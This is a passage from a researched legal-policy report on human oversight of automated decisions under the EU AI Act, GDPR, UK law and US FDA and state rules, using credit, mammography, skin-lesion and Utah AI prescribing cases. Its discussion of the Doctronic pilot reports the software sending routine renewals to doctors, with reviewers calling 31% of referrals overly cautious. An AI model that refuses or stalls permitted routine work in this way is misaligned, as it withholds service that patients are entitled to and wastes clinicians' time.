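- stay alert to automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse an output;
- stop it.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and suspend its use if it appears dangerous.

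None of this requires a person to approve each output. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, summarises the duty as one to ensure that a human can override the system, which does not require a human to be present. The word "reverse" in Article 14 also implies that some outputs will take effect before anyone intervenes. A bank could perhaps let software refuse loans overnight and still comply, provided that a credit officer who understands the model tracks the refusals, can reopen any file and can switch the system off. How much more oversight the bank needs depends on the risk. If a mistake cannot be undone, a person may have to be able to step in before the decision takes effect.

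The requirement that overseers have authority excludes some arrangements that look like oversight. The EDPS gives the example of the algorithm that England's exam regulator used to set school-leavers' grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. A similar group could not provide the oversight described in Article 26, however expert its members were.

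Bauer cites draft European Commission guidelines under which a system also stays high-risk if the employee placed between it and the customer cannot in practice overturn its output. Bauer adds that a regulator can check that a firm appointed and trained an overseer but can't easily see whether that overseer would stop a bad decision. Bauer runs a compliance firm and so has a commercial interest in the problem, but the observation seems right, and inspectors may end up checking only paperwork as a result.

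Human oversight that satisfies Article 14 of the AI Act may not be enough to take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. Someone who supervises ten thousand loan decisions a day has no meaningful part in most of them, so those decisions remain fully automated and the lender still needs one of Article 22's exceptions. The AI Act's preamble confirms that classifying a system as high-risk does not make its use lawful under other EU laws.

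### Which uses are high-risk, and from when

The EU AI Act identifies high-risk systems in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as credit scoring. Annex I lists product safety laws, including those on medical devices, and a system covered by one of these laws is high-risk if an outside body must assess it before sale. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs such an assessment.

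| Use | Status under the AI Act | Oversight rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing a person's creditworthiness or setting a credit score | High-risk, Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Detecting financial fraud | Exempt from the credit category | – |
| Assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance | High-risk, Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Pricing car or home insurance | Not listed | – |
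| Public authorities' decisions on eligibility for benefits and healthcare | High-risk, Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Triage of emergency patients | High-risk, Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices that need outside assessment | High-risk, Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

The Act covers software that sets the price of a private health policy, but its insurance category does not mention software that decides whether to pay a claim, although that decision may matter far more to the patient. Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply to an automatic denial.

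The GDPR's restriction on fully automated decisions can also apply to fraud detection, because the AI Act exempts fraud detection only from its own credit category. If a bank's software freezes someone's account and they cannot pay their rent, the effect is clearly significant. The GDPR's preamble mentions fraud prevention as a purpose for which a law might authorise such decisions, so the bank should be able to point to such a law or to another exception.

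*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set the dates in the table. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before the rules for Annex III systems would have begun to apply. Its preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and unprepared national authorities. The regulation took machinery off the main Annex I list but left medical devices there. However, it allows the Commission to limit particular AI Act requirements for products on that list if their own safety laws already give equivalent protection. The Commission could therefore change how Article 14 applies to medical software before August 2028.

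Some systems may stay outside the high-risk rules for longer. The rules will cover a system already on the market on the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This gives firms an incentive to launch before the deadline and then to avoid calling any update significant. A lender that retrains its credit model every month, for example, could argue that the design is still the same. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

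### The proposal to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the Commission also proposed changing the GDPR. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups that opposes the plan, says the new Article 22 would allow automated decisions under certain conditions, whereas the current one prohibits them with exceptions. This is partly a change in wording, because the three grounds for automating a decision would stay. The change to the contract exception is more substantial, because a lender could treat automation as necessary even if an employee could have made the same decision. That would remove the main legal doubt about automated lending. The proposal would not change the right to human intervention or the stricter rule for health data.

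Member states seem to have resisted the new structure more than the looser contract test. An early draft from the Council, where national governments negotiate, appeared to drop the new structure, and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed its removal. As of May, the preamble to a later draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), still appeared to let a firm automate a decision that a human could also take. If several automated methods worked equally well, the firm would have to choose the least intrusive one.

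The Council of the EU announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026), and the position's final wording may differ from the May draft. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it and that the European Parliament should settle its own position in February. Members of Parliament have many amendments to consider, and *Ranking*, by the privacy campaign group noyb, covers more than 1,000 on the GDPR and online tracking. Talks between the institutions can start only once Parliament has a position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). EU leaders had wanted a deal before the end of 2026, according to the Council's June note, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). They will not get one by then, and the existing Article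 22 remains in force.

### Britain's more permissive rule

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D. For most decisions, a firm can now rely on almost any of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, including its own legitimate interests unless the individual's interests outweigh them. For these decisions, it no longer has to show that automation is necessary for a contract, find a law that authorises it or get explicit consent.

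The firm must still give the person affected information about the decision, let them make representations, arrange human intervention if they ask for it and let them contest the outcome. These safeguards are close to the EU's. The main difference is that a British lender has much less to justify before it automates.

Under the new law, as in the regulator's draft guidance, the test is whether a decision had "meaningful human involvement", and a firm must also consider how far the decision depends on profiling. The rules still apply to a lender whose clerk approves automated refusals without reviewing them. Ministers can issue regulations that define particular kinds of involvement as meaningful or not. A future government could use this power to stop nominal review, or to permit it, without another Act.

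For health data, Parliament kept most of the old restriction. Without the person's explicit consent, a firm needs a substantial public interest, and the decision must also be necessary for a contract or authorised by law. The EU Court gave the SCHUFA ruling after Brexit, so British courts may take it into account but are not bound by it. It is therefore less certain whether a British credit agency makes a decision when it produces a score.

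### A refused loan

Suppose someone in Germany applies online to borrow €5,000. The bank buys a credit score, and its software compares the score with a cut-off and refuses the loan within seconds. Article 22 of the GDPR applies, and the bank will probably rely on the contract exception, although it is doubtful whether a fully automated decision is necessary for the contract. If the score determined the outcome, the credit agency has also made an automated decision and must justify it separately.

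The applicant can now also use the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225), whose rules member states had to apply from 20 November 2026. It covers most consumer loans up to €100,000, but not mortgages. If the lender's assessment of creditworthiness involves automated processing, the applicant has a right to human intervention, which includes a clear explanation of the assessment, a chance to give their own view, and a review of both the assessment and the decision.

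The word "involves" makes this right broader than the one in the GDPR, so a bank cannot avoid it by having an underwriter take part, even if the underwriter reviews the application carefully. The directive also requires a lender that refuses an application after automated processing to tell the applicant about the processing and about the right to a human assessment. Lenders may not use health data or information from social networks to assess applicants.

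The directive is less clear about how good the review must be. It does not set a minimum review time or require the reviewer to work without seeing the original score, so a bank might ask an employee to run the same model again and confirm the result. The 2018 guidelines on the GDPR set a higher standard, under which the reviewer should be able to change the decision and should thoroughly examine all the relevant data, including anything new from the applicant. National laws may set clearer requirements, since each member state has to write the directive into its own law.

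The applicant would do best to start with the explanation. If it shows that the software counted a debt they repaid last year, a reviewer can easily correct that. If the data are right and the applicant falls below the cut-off, the reviewer may have nothing to correct. No one has a right to the loan, and the directive allows a lender to grant credit only if the assessment suggests the borrower is likely to repay.

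From December 2027, the AI Act should require an overseer with power over the scoring system, unless the system was on the market before then and has not changed significantly. The Act also gives people harmed by a decision the right to have the deployer explain what part a high-risk system played in it. That would add little to this applicant's existing rights.

After a fully automated refusal, a British applicant in the same position would get information, a chance to make their case and a human review, much as the German applicant would. But if an underwriter was meaningfully involved, British data protection law gives the applicant no right to a second human review, whereas the directive gives the German applicant one because software played a part.

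### An automated medical all-clear

It is less obvious that Article 22 applies when software such as Vara's Autonomous Triage gives a woman the all-clear after a mammogram with no radiologist involved. A correct all-clear leaves her life unchanged, but a wrong one may mean that a cancer grows until her next screening, perhaps two years later. The EU Court reads "decision" broadly, and the 2018 guidelines treat decisions that affect access to health services as significant. The credit rulings do not settle whether the ban covers such cases, but a cautious screening programme would assume that it does.

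The screening programme would then need explicit consent or legislation, because the software uses health data. Consent is workable if a woman who refuses can have a radiologist read her images at no disadvantage. The programme would have to keep enough radiologists for everyone who refuses, and if many do, it saves less. Alternatively, a country could authorise automated reading, with safeguards, in the law that governs its screening programme. Staff would then not have to ask each woman for consent, and the legislature would be accountable for the choice.

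The right to human intervention is almost useless to a woman who is wrongly told she doesn't have cancer. Review on request was designed for people who know a decision went against them, such as refused borrowers. She has no reason to question good news and may discover the error only when she has symptoms. Any protection has to come from people who look for errors without waiting for a complaint.

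The AI Act could help with that from August 2028, since the hospital or screening programme would need someone competent to monitor the software and stop it. That person could notice that a clinic is finding fewer cancers than expected and send all its images back to radiologists, but could not override a particular all-clear they had no reason to look at. Vara's product may not have to meet these requirements in 2028 if it is already on the market and its design stays much the same. If it is intended for public authorities, the 2030 deadline applies.

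Another EU law, the radiation safety directive 2013/59/Euratom, may be a bigger obstacle. It requires every medical X-ray to take place under the clinical responsibility of a practitioner, which includes evaluating the result. One could argue that a radiologist who sets the software's limits and audits a sample meets this requirement, or equally that nobody can evaluate an image they have never seen. The answer may depend on how each country has written the directive into national law. A CE certificate does not resolve this, because it does not determine who may practise medicine with the device.

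Britain's looser rules would not help the screening programme much. A mammogram is health data, so the programme would still need consent or legal authorisation, and British radiation regulations also require a clinical evaluation of each exposure.

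## American law on medical AI that acts without a clinician

In the United States, states license doctors, nurses and pharmacists and can punish anyone who practises without a licence. The FDA, a federal agency, decides which medical devices companies may sell. This division worked well when licensed surgeons used devices such as scalpels, but software that decides on a treatment by itself is harder to classify. Federal law has no general ban on automated decisions like the one in Article 22 of the GDPR, so whether a hospital or company may remove the clinician depends mostly on state licensing laws and FDA device rules.

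### Why the FDA cares whether a clinician is present

Federal law treats a product as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, and software can qualify. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions. The software must meet all four of these conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart trace.
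2. It works with medical information about the patient, or with general medical information such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional or gives them recommendations.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The last two conditions require a professional. The FDA's guidance on the exemption, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), states that software giving recommendations to patients or their carers is a device. A company that removes the clinician can therefore lose the exemption even if its software is unchanged.

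A program could be exempt if it checks a patient's medicines for interactions, compares the patient's answers with guidelines, and tells a doctor that a renewal looks appropriate and why. If it sends the renewal straight to a pharmacy, no professional reviews its reasoning before the decision takes effect. The FDA counts pharmacists as health professionals, but the pharmacist receives a finished prescription rather than a recommendation with reasons. On this reading, Doctronic's software would be a device once doctors stop approving renewals in advance, and it may have been one from the start because the chatbot deals directly with patients.

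The FDA chooses not to enforce its device requirements for some low-risk software, including some that patients use. Riskier products generally need the agency's clearance or approval before sale.

Software that reads scans fails the first condition, so it is a device whether or not a radiologist checks its work. But the FDA authorises a device for a particular use, so a company with permission to sell software as an aid to radiologists would normally need new permission to sell it as a replacement for them.

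The fourth condition mainly concerns how the developer designs the software, rather than how clinicians use it. The FDA recommends that developers describe the data and studies behind the software in plain language and point out any missing information about the patient. The software can remain exempt even if a busy doctor ignores this information and accepts every recommendation. A company can therefore avoid FDA review by adding a clinician who catches few or no errors.

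The FDA takes automation bias into account mainly where time is short. It holds that software for urgent decisions cannot meet the fourth condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the software's reasoning. A sepsis alarm is therefore a device even though it alerts a clinician. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley, objects that the FDA supports its concern with a single aerospace conference paper from 2004. That is a thin basis for a rule on medical software, although the concern may still be correct.

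### What the FDA relaxed in January 2026

The FDA revised this guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a small correction later that month. Under the 2022 version, software that gave a clinician one answer instead of a list of options was a device. The agency now says it will not enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One of its examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics.

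The FDA also relaxed its oversight of risk scores. Without FDA regulation, a program may estimate a patient's risk of a future heart attack or stroke from their weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA will still regulate a program that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours.

Cooley reads the change as allowing software that gives a single recommendation to count as a non-device. The FDA's wording is more cautious, and FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) calls it "a bit confusing". Software that provides a specific diagnosis or treatment instruction still fails the third condition, and the FDA has said only that it does not intend to act in certain cases. The guidance does not bind the agency, so future leaders could reverse this policy without Congress.

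None of these changes lets software act without a clinician. In the FDA's examples, a professional considers the recommendation and in many cases must revise and finalise it. But the changes may make that review more superficial, because a doctor who sees one antibiotic instead of five only has to agree with the software's choice.

In *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, Goodman and Morgan (2026) expect many generative tools that suggest diagnoses or take medical histories to reach clinics without FDA vetting. They also worry about systems that act alone and refer difficult cases to a doctor. They compare that doctor to a school principal who learns of a problem only when a student turns up at the office. Such referrals depend on the system recognising its own limits, and they think AI is much worse at this than at passing medical exams.

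The head of Utah's AI office told Perrone that Doctronic had erred toward caution, often sending uncontroversial cases to doctors. That is mildly reassuring, but a system that refers too many easy cases can still miss some of the hard ones, and only a review of the cases it didn't refer would reveal that.

### Whether an AI prescriber is a device or practises medicine

Utah and Doctronic argue that prescribing is part of the practice of medicine, which the states regulate. If so, Utah can waive its own licensing rules and let the software prescribe. The argument has some merit, because states have long decided who may prescribe.

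Bressman thinks generative AI resembles a practitioner more than a device, but argues in *Health Affairs Forefront* that Utah's use of it meets the definition of a device under the FDA's own guidance. In *The First AI Drug Prescriber*, published in *JAMA*, Aaron and Robertson (2026) also consider the FDA's role, and quote a description of the system as one that "mirrors the clinical decision-making process a licensed physician would follow". Both sides can use that description, because it makes the software sound like a practitioner but also makes clear that the company intends it for treating patients, as the device definition requires.

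*Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, from the Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre at Harvard, makes a related case about ChatGPT Health. OpenAI launched the service in January 2026 and says it is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. The article argues that the FDA can look past such disclaimers to a product's design and how customers actually use it. It also argues that people will ask about a lingering cough, and that a company that doesn't prevent this intends it. That inference is debatable, because a firm can foresee a use without intending it. The case against Doctronic doesn't need that inference, since renewing someone's blood-pressure drug is plainly treatment.

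The two descriptions, as a device and as medical practice, are also compatible. A pacemaker is a device, and implanting one is medical practice. The FDA may not interfere with a practitioner's use of a legally marketed device on a patient, but that protection does not help a company whose device never became legal to market. Under current law, the argument that Doctronic's software is a device therefore seems stronger, and the argument about medical practice is better as a reason to change the law.

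Federal drug law poses another problem for Utah, because it allows pharmacies to dispense a prescription drug only on the order of a "practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug". Since states do the licensing, Utah could argue that its waiver is enough, although the waiver excuses software from needing a licence rather than giving it one. The summary of AP's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) suggests that Utah officials waived both state and federal requirements, but a state has no power to waive federal ones.

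For now, the dispute has little practical effect because the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. Its commissioner spoke in January of wanting to "get out of the way". Doctronic's executives would not tell Perrone whether they had sought the agency's permission. Private citizens cannot sue to enforce the federal device rules, so the pilot can continue if the FDA does nothing. The remaining safeguards are largely those in Utah's agreement with the company, because the state has suspended its usual check on prescribers and the FDA has not applied its usual check on devices.

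The FDA's silence is not a ruling that the software is legal, and its policy may change. In August, Reuter (2026) reported in *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations* that the agency had published a discussion paper on the "unique risks" and potential of generative AI in patient care. The American Medical Association called for oversight based on risk. According to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*, some legal experts questioned the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that by November the FDA had received hundreds of comments and still planned to develop a policy.

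### A bill to let AI prescribe

Congress could settle much of this. In January 2025 David Schweikert, a Republican congressman from Arizona, introduced H.R. 238, the Healthy Technology Act. The text in AGORA's *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, would add AI to the practitioners who may prescribe under federal drug law, on two conditions:

- a state statute authorises the AI to prescribe the drug in question;
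- the FDA has approved, cleared or otherwise authorised the AI.

Utah's pilot would fail the second condition unless Doctronic obtained FDA authorisation. It might also fail the first, because the state acted through a waiver and an agreement with one company, although Utah could cite the statute that created its sandbox. So a bill written to legalise AI prescribing would require more than Utah did.

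The bill would not require a doctor to review any prescription. Stephan Fihn, a physician at the University of Washington, complained in ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025) that it did not distinguish between low-risk and high-risk drugs. States could draw that distinction, since the bill requires state authorisation for each drug. Schweikert argued that automation would free people from paperwork and that doctors need help to keep up with medical knowledge.

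Bressman takes the bill's existence as a sign that the law is at least unsettled. This is weak evidence, because the bill would "clarify" that AI can qualify, according to its full title, and supporters may believe the law already allows it. The bill has made little progress. A similar bill from 2023 died in committee, and the new one was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee in late July 2026, according to PolicySoup's tracking page, *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025). It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

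### UpDoc and treatment plans set in advance

UpDoc has taken the federal route with software that helps people with type 2 diabetes manage their medication. *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*, an alert from the law firm McGuireWoods, reports that UpDoc announced FDA clearance on 25 June 2026, though the clearance letter was dated 23 December 2025. UpDoc calls its product the first medical-device software with a large language model that talks to patients.

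A clinician first sets a treatment plan. The patient then reports information by voice or chat, and the software applies the plan and gives the patient new instructions. The clinician could set the rules for changing a dose without approving each change, but would still make the main medical decision for each patient. Doctronic's chatbot has more discretion because it assesses whether the existing treatment remains appropriate.

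The clearance appears to conflict with two statements about the FDA. Bressman wrote in April that the agency had yet to authorise a generative model. UpDoc's clearance letter was dated four months earlier, but the company had not yet announced the clearance. In July an FDA spokesperson told Perrone that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots. The spokesperson may have regarded UpDoc's product as medication software with a chat feature, which is roughly how the clearance summary describes it.

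UpDoc obtained a 510(k) clearance, which requires a company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. That route suits software that carries out a doctor's plan. The maker of a system that chose treatments itself might struggle to find an equivalent and need a more demanding review. McGuireWoods expects clinical AI to remain a support tool because of state licensing laws and demands for a human in the loop. That may prove right about prescribing for some years, but federal device law has no general requirement that a clinician be involved in every case. The FDA has already authorised software that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the image.

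### States that forbid AI to act alone, and states that invite it

Illinois has gone furthest in the opposite direction from Utah, at least for mental health. Since August 2025, only licensed professionals may provide therapy there, and a company may not offer it to the public through AI alone. Therapists may use AI for administrative work and to draft treatment plans, if they review and approve the plans. They may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions or conduct therapeutic conversations with clients. The state can impose a fine of up to $10,000 for each violation.

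Illinois law requires case-by-case review of AI-generated treatment plans, but it bars chatbots from conducting therapy sessions even if a therapist reads every message afterwards. FDA clearance would not by itself give a therapy chatbot the licence that Illinois requires. The law exempts self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy, so a company may be able to avoid it by describing a chatbot as a wellness companion.

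Other states are making it easier for AI to act. Texas and Wyoming are waiving rules for AI companies, according to Perrone, and legislators in Iowa and Idaho have proposed licences for AI medical services. Many of these bills follow a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours AI in medicine. Its health policy director attributes the opposition mainly to doctors' fears for their income. In October, Vaidya (2026) reported in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that Utah had approved three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review.

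*States are writing their own playbook* (Horowitz, 2026) describes similar differences between states in December over chatbot disclosures, software that takes notes during appointments, and mental health. A company may therefore be able to offer a service in Salt Lake City that would be illegal in Chicago. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license doctors, is trying to make state rules more alike. It wants tighter oversight and clearer accountability for AI that diagnoses conditions or renews prescriptions, according to *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI* (Landi, 2026). The federation's recommendations have no effect until individual boards adopt them, and Utah has already launched a pilot without consulting its board.

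The federal government may also try to remove state restrictions. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order authorising the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that it considers onerous. The order does not cancel any state law, so the department would have to persuade a court that federal law or the Constitution overrides the state law. A law like Illinois's should be easier to defend than most, because states have regulated the medical professions for more than a century.

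Congress has more power to override licensing rules. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33* (Schweikert, 2026), proposed in June 2026, would do so within military healthcare. The military's pharmacy programme would treat a prescription from an authorised AI as if a licensed clinician had written it, "notwithstanding any law" on licensing. Inside the United States, the AI would still need authorisation under a state statute. For patients abroad, the Secretary of Defense could choose the authorisation process instead. The FDA would have to authorise the software in either case.

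## Medical AI systems that already decide without a clinician

Since 2018, regulators in the United States and Europe have let a few AI systems decide medical cases without a clinician. Most of these systems read images and act alone only when they find nothing wrong, leaving the other cases to a clinician. Utah's pilots go further by letting software keep a patient on a drug or even choose one. The evidence for these permissions varies in quality, and some of it comes from studies in which clinicians still checked every case.

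### Eyes and chests

IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in April 2018, checks for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina that can blind people with diabetes. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in twelve months, without needing a doctor to interpret the photographs. Since a specialist examines everyone it refers, the riskiest decision the software makes alone is to have a patient wait a year for another test.

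The FDA relied on a trial of 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The software detected about 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90% of the rest. At that rate, about one in eight people who needed a specialist would get a false all-clear. But about half of Americans with diabetes were not seeing an eye doctor every year, so for many the alternative was no test. The trial is good evidence for this use because it tested the software in the kind of clinic and role it was meant for.

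ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, obtained a European CE certificate in 2022. It reports a chest X-ray as normal if it is highly confident that the image shows no abnormality, and sends every other X-ray to a radiologist. Oxipit said that the software had processed more than 500,000 X-rays under supervision at its pilot sites without a clinically relevant error. This is the company's own count, and the number of errors found depends on how thoroughly people looked for them.

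### Skin lesions in the NHS

DERM, from the British company Skin Analytics, assesses moles and other skin lesions in patients whom GPs have urgently referred for suspected skin cancer. Staff photograph the lesion through a magnifying lens, and the software estimates whether it is cancerous, precancerous or benign. If the result is benign, hospitals that use DERM autonomously can discharge the patient without a dermatologist looking at the pictures. Suspicious lesions go to a dermatologist.

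The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on what to buy, conditionally recommended DERM in May 2025. Hospitals may use it for three years while they collect the evidence NICE still wants. NICE thought the software could roughly halve the number of these patients who need to see a dermatologist. NHS England added its own guidance in December 2025.

One of NICE's conditions is that a clinician must also check DERM's assessment of any patient with black or brown skin, which is called a second read. Skin cancer is rarer in these patients, so the studies included too few of them to show how well DERM works for them. The second read helps protect them from errors, whose rate in this group nobody has measured, and provides some of the missing data. But some of these patients may wait longer for an all-clear than a white patient with a similar mole.

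Software can also miss a fair number of cancers even when nearly all its discharges are correct. Suppose that 600 of 10,000 referred patients have skin cancer, and that the software misses 5% of them, or 30 people. If it discharges 5,000 patients, 99.4% of its discharges are correct. A hospital could truthfully advertise that figure, but one cancer patient in twenty would still have gone home untreated. Judging such a system requires knowing the share of discharges that are correct, the share of cancers missed, and how quickly the missed patients come back.

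### Mammograms

Vara's Autonomous Triage, which reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist, received its certificate in September 2026. The company's main study, PRAIM, tested AI as an assistant to radiologists and covered 463,094 women at twelve German screening sites between 2021 and 2023. Radiologists who used the software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.7 per 1,000 without it, and they did not call more women back for further tests. The radiologists chose whether to use the software, so the women were not randomly assigned to the two groups, though the study adjusted for known differences.

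However, PRAIM tested AI-supported reading, not autonomous triage. Two radiologists still read each mammogram. The software labelled some exams as normal and prompted radiologists to look again if they were about to pass an exam it had rated highly suspicious. Some of the extra cancers were probably found on that second look, when the software and the radiologist could each catch what the other had missed. Autonomous triage removes the radiologist from the exams it clears, so it may not bring the same improvement.

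PRAIM offers some indirect evidence, because radiologists also read the exams that the software had labelled normal. The software alone would have missed any cancers they found there. But the radiologists could see the label, which may have made them less careful, and a cancer that both missed would show up only later. In a better test, radiologists would read a random sample of cleared mammograms without knowing the software's conclusion, and researchers would then follow all the women until their next screening.

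### How Utah let a chatbot renew prescriptions

Unlike the image readers, Doctronic's software would authorise continued treatment without a clinician. The company signed an agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in October 2025, and the state announced the pilot on 6 January 2026. In the agreement, the state's licensing division promises not to punish the company for unlicensed practice when the software authorises a prescription renewal. It also promises not to discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on such a renewal, provided the clinician relied on the software and had no direct contact with the patient.

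The second promise matters because every prescription still carries a doctor's name. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes this doctor as the "prescriber of record", a practitioner accountable for every order. But once doctors stop approving renewals in advance, the prescriber of record may never have seen the case. The office also assures patients that the licensing standards for these professionals are "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with the signed agreement.

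Before the launch, there was little evidence that the software could do this job. Doctronic's proposal, which is part of the agreement, cites a study of 500 urgent-care video consultations. The software's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Both of Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study. More importantly, diagnosing a sore throat is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a blood-pressure drug for another 90 days.

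The state relied on more than that study. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) reports that several medical professionals reviewed the plan before launch and suggested many changes, and that the state adopted a good number of them. This seems enough to start a trial in which a doctor approves every renewal, but it would not have been enough to let the software act alone, which the agreement does not allow at the start.

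### The three phases

In phase one, doctors approve each renewal in advance, but accounts of phase two differ. Under the signed agreement, doctors review every decision for 1,000 patients after it is made. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check a 10% sample in phase two and make random checks in phase three. If the state has accepted the lighter review, it should say so, because phase two is the first in which a mistake could reach a patient.

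The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has changed the conditions for leaving phase one. Originally the whole service could advance after 250 prescriptions. Now each group of medicines advances separately after 250 prescriptions in that group, and the office must still approve the move. The agreement's drug list has at least nine categories, such as heart drugs, contraceptives and eye drops. If these are the groups, doctors will have to approve at least 2,250 renewals before all of them can advance.

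The new rule is an improvement because, under the old one, a good record on allergy tablets could have helped free the software to renew blood thinners. Its practical drawback is that groups of drugs that few patients use may stay in phase one for a long time, though the state will also know least about those drugs.

The agreement is less specific about how well the software must perform. It lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often doctors agree with the software, but sets no minimum scores. The office writes that its pilots ordinarily must reach a numerical threshold for how often doctors agree with the software before they move to lighter review, but it gives no figure for Doctronic.

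### The first results

In May 2026, Utah published data from the first five months. According to Fierce Healthcare, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first doctor to review these recommendations agreed with 91% of them and asked for more information on the rest, which then went to a second doctor. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two doctors considered the renewal appropriate.

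ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* reports that the software sent the other 28% of cases to a doctor, for reasons such as complications and the need for new laboratory tests. Reviewers agreed with 69% of the referrals made on clinical grounds and called the other 31% overly cautious.

Applied to 1,000 requests, these percentages look like this:

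- The software recommends about 720 renewals. The first doctor questions about 65 of them, and in about 22 cases the second doctor does not approve the renewal either.
- It refers about 280 requests to a doctor, who could have expected the software to handle up to 87 of them.

The software was too cautious about four times as often as it recommended a renewal that neither doctor would approve. A system of this kind should err toward caution. In the 22 cases that neither doctor would approve, the doctors wanted more information and may have approved some of the renewals after getting it, so those renewals were not necessarily dangerous. But without a doctor's review, all 22 prescriptions would have gone to a pharmacy.

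The 97% figure is also biased upward. A second doctor reviewed a recommendation only if the first had questioned it, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. A fairer method would also send the second doctor some of the renewals that the first had approved, without revealing the first doctor's opinion. The choice of figure could decide whether a pilot advances. Utah requires at least 95% agreement in its newer acne pilot, and Doctronic would fail that test on the first doctor's answers but pass it on the combined figure.

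Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the renewals. They may have been honest, but their employer wants to reach the next phase. They also judged each renewal on the information the chatbot had gathered, so symptoms the chatbot missed would not show up in the agreement rate.

*Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other. If this result holds in a larger sample, it would be good evidence that the software follows ordinary practice, but weaker evidence that its decisions are safe. Doctors can agree and still be wrong, particularly when they all read the same notes.

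Adam Oskowitz, a doctor and co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals in response to the overly cautious referrals. That would save doctors' time, but it would probably also let through some cases that reviewers thought the software was right to refer. The 91% was measured before any such change, so Utah would have good reason to restart the count of 250 afterward.

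The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months after launch, records no reports of serious incidents. The company rated the risk from disagreements between its software and its doctors as "minor-to-moderate" at most. These are reassuring signs, though one would hope for no serious incidents when a doctor approves each renewal. Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, which the office considers unlikely to harm typical users.

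There is even less evidence of benefit. At launch, the state promised to track whether patients took their medicines more reliably and whether costs fell (Utah Department of Commerce, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026). The state and Doctronic later agreed to focus on safety first and leave most of these measurements for later phases. So far, the state has anecdotes about patients who liked the service's languages and opening hours, and about some pharmacists who found it convenient.

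Doctronic's other founder, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare that repeat use was "off the charts". This suggests patients find the service useful, but it does not show that they would otherwise have gone without their medicine. Pavelle also attributes about 30% of missed medication to obstacles in getting a prescription, but his figure includes patients who cannot afford the drug, and a quick renewal does not help them much.

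### The medical board's challenge

Eleven of the Utah Medical Licensing Board's fourteen members signed a request to suspend the pilot immediately. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce argued in its reply that the pilot was already safe because a licensed doctor reviewed every refill. It reminded the Board that its role was advisory and objected in a footnote that the Board should have agreed on such a letter in a public meeting.

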